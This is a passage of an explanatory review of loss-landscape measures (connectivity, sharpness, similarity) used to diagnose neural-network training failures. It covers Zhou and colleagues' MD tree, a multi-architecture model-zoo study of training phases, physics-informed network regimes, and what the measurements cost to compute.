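MD tree is a decision tree that splits configurations by training error, then by connectivity, and then by sharpness or similarity. Zhou and colleagues fixed this order in advance, based on the phases, and fitted only the thresholds. In one example, two configurations underfitted, with validation errors of 28.0% and 24.2%. The first had poor connectivity, which indicated a problem with its size, while the second had good connectivity, which indicated a problem with its optimiser settings. The room for improvement confirmed both diagnoses.

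(Zhou and colleagues define connectivity as minus the training error at t*, without comparing it with the ends. The earlier pair that scored +15 would score −5 on this scale, so thresholds from the two papers are not interchangeable.)

They tested the tree on another 1,690 configurations, trained with 10% wrong labels, leaving out those that already had the best setting. The results on the two main questions were:

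| Question | Trained models used to fit the tree | MD tree | Advantage over a tree using training and validation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is network size or batch size the bigger fault? | 160 | 74.1% | 18.3 points |
| Is the batch size too large or too small? | 96 | 87.7% | 14.9 points |

On the first question, which had two possible answers, the rival tree was right only about 56% of the time. MD tree did better but was still wrong in about a quarter of cases. Part of its advantage came from the fixed order of its splits. With only 12 trained models to learn from, an ordinary decision tree using the same landscape measurements did 12.7 points worse than MD tree on the batch-size question.

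The thresholds transferred fairly well to larger networks. On the batch-size question, a tree fitted to networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters was right 82.6% of the time on a test set that included networks with up to 44.7 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 91.3% once the fitting set included networks with 100,000 parameters, because smaller networks had consistently poor connectivity, so the tree had no examples of the other phases. For the question about network size, Zhou and colleagues tested transfer from small datasets to large ones, with 78.2% accuracy, but not from small networks to large ones.

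They also tested whether better diagnosis leads to better networks. They used the tree's diagnosis to decide whether to increase the width or change the batch size, then moved that setting one step along the grid. Test accuracy rose by an average of 1.73 points with MD tree, 1.42 with the tree using validation results, and 1.19 with a random choice. A perfect diagnosis would have gained 1.92. When they instead took the best possible step in the chosen direction, the gains were 8.10 points with MD tree and 6.33 with the validation tree.

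### The phases in other architectures

In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) looked for the phases in a much wider range of networks. They trained about 2,500 networks with 11,000 to 900 million parameters, grouped into 12 collections. Ten collections contained ResNets or vision transformers for image classification, one contained GPT-2 language models, and one contained networks that solve a physics equation.

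The phases appeared in all 12 collections. The networks with high test performance always lay inside a considerably larger region of low training loss, which supports the separation between fitting and generalising. Schürholt and colleagues call phase III "undersized", even though its networks fit their training data. (Their definitions also swap the labels that Yang and colleagues gave to the two parts of phase IV, so IV-A is the better half in one paper and the worse half in the other.)

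The positions of the boundaries depended on the architecture and task. Wide transformers trained at a high temperature crossed an abrupt transition that the ResNets did not show. Yang and colleagues had already found that translation transformers remained poorly connected up to the largest width they tried, and that stopping training early improved their test accuracy considerably. For those transformers and for GPT-2, however, the researchers calculated connectivity from the loss instead of the error rate, so a value of −10 for a language model can't be compared directly with the same value for an image classifier. Schürholt and colleagues say using the loss also makes the GPT-2 measurements noisier.

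The GPT-2 models had an average training loss of 0.91 and an average test loss of 5.97, so many of them had evidently memorised much of their text, which is unusual for language models. Schürholt and colleagues expect the same phases in much larger models if the data grows in proportion, but such models usually see most of their text only once.

### When a good fit is sharp

The clearest exceptions come from networks that model physical systems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, studied five families of these networks, varying the difficulty of the physics and the amount of data but not the size of the network. They found three regimes: well-trained, with low training loss and test error; under-trained, with both high; and over-trained, with low training loss but high test error. Because the regimes are defined partly by test error, they describe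 how a network generalised and can't be used to predict it from training data alone.

Poor optimisation can easily be mistaken for a lack of capacity, as one result with physics-informed networks shows. These networks learn to satisfy an equation at a set of chosen points. In the convection equation, a coefficient β sets how fast a wave travels, and a larger β makes training harder. With the standard method, which adds violations of the equation to the loss, training failed above a β of about 25. An augmented Lagrangian method, which enforces the equation more strictly, raised the limit to about 50. The network was the same size in both cases, so it already had enough capacity for the harder problems.

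In the same networks, curvature often grew as training succeeded. The largest eigenvalue rose most steeply when the training loss was falling fastest, which Wang and colleagues call "deceptive sharpness". They also found "deceptive flatness", in which networks trained on hard versions of a reaction-diffusion equation ended up on flat plateaus with a high training loss. Schürholt and colleagues found that their best physics networks were among the sharpest.

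Wang and colleagues attribute this to the unusual landscapes of physics problems. The loss function is probably part of the cause. Physics-informed networks minimise squared errors, whose curvature does not vanish at a perfect fit, so there is no reason to expect a good solution to be flat.

Good connectivity can also be misleading. For β = 40, Wang and colleagues drew a curve between a solution from the standard method and one from the augmented Lagrangian method. Judging by the training loss, both solutions lay in the same basin, but their test errors were very different.

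### What the measurements cost

Zhou and colleagues report that measuring sharpness adds 0.2% to the time needed to train five networks, and measuring connectivity adds 7%. A single training run took about 3,500 seconds and one connectivity search about 1,230, or 35% as long. Someone who has only one network must first train a second with the same settings, so the two steps together take 135% as long as the original run. Both steps also need the training data. Across their whole collection, Schürholt and colleagues spent 30 days on training and 14 on landscape measurements, using the same hardware.

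There are substitutes that need less computation, but they provide less information. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* proposes a curvature estimate that is practical for large language models, although sharpness is the least reliable of these measurements as a guide to generalisation. Schürholt and colleagues tried to predict connectivity from simple statistics of ResNet18 weights. The predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they were much worse than always guessing the average.

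A validation set is still the better tool for choosing a network, because it directly measures performance on new examples. None of these studies shows that selecting networks by landscape measurements works better than selecting them by validation error, and MD tree needs validation errors to label the models it learns from. Its advantage is that it can find the cause of a failure from final results alone. Similarity and connectivity can also help when there are too few examples to set some aside for validation, since both use only training data.

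A sweep with several seeds at each width already provides the second network needed to check connectivity, so the check takes about a third of a run's computation per width. For a single ResNet that does badly, the alternative is to retrain it at 1.5 times the width. This takes roughly 2.25 times the original computation, which grows with the square of the width, but it directly tests whether the network was too small.
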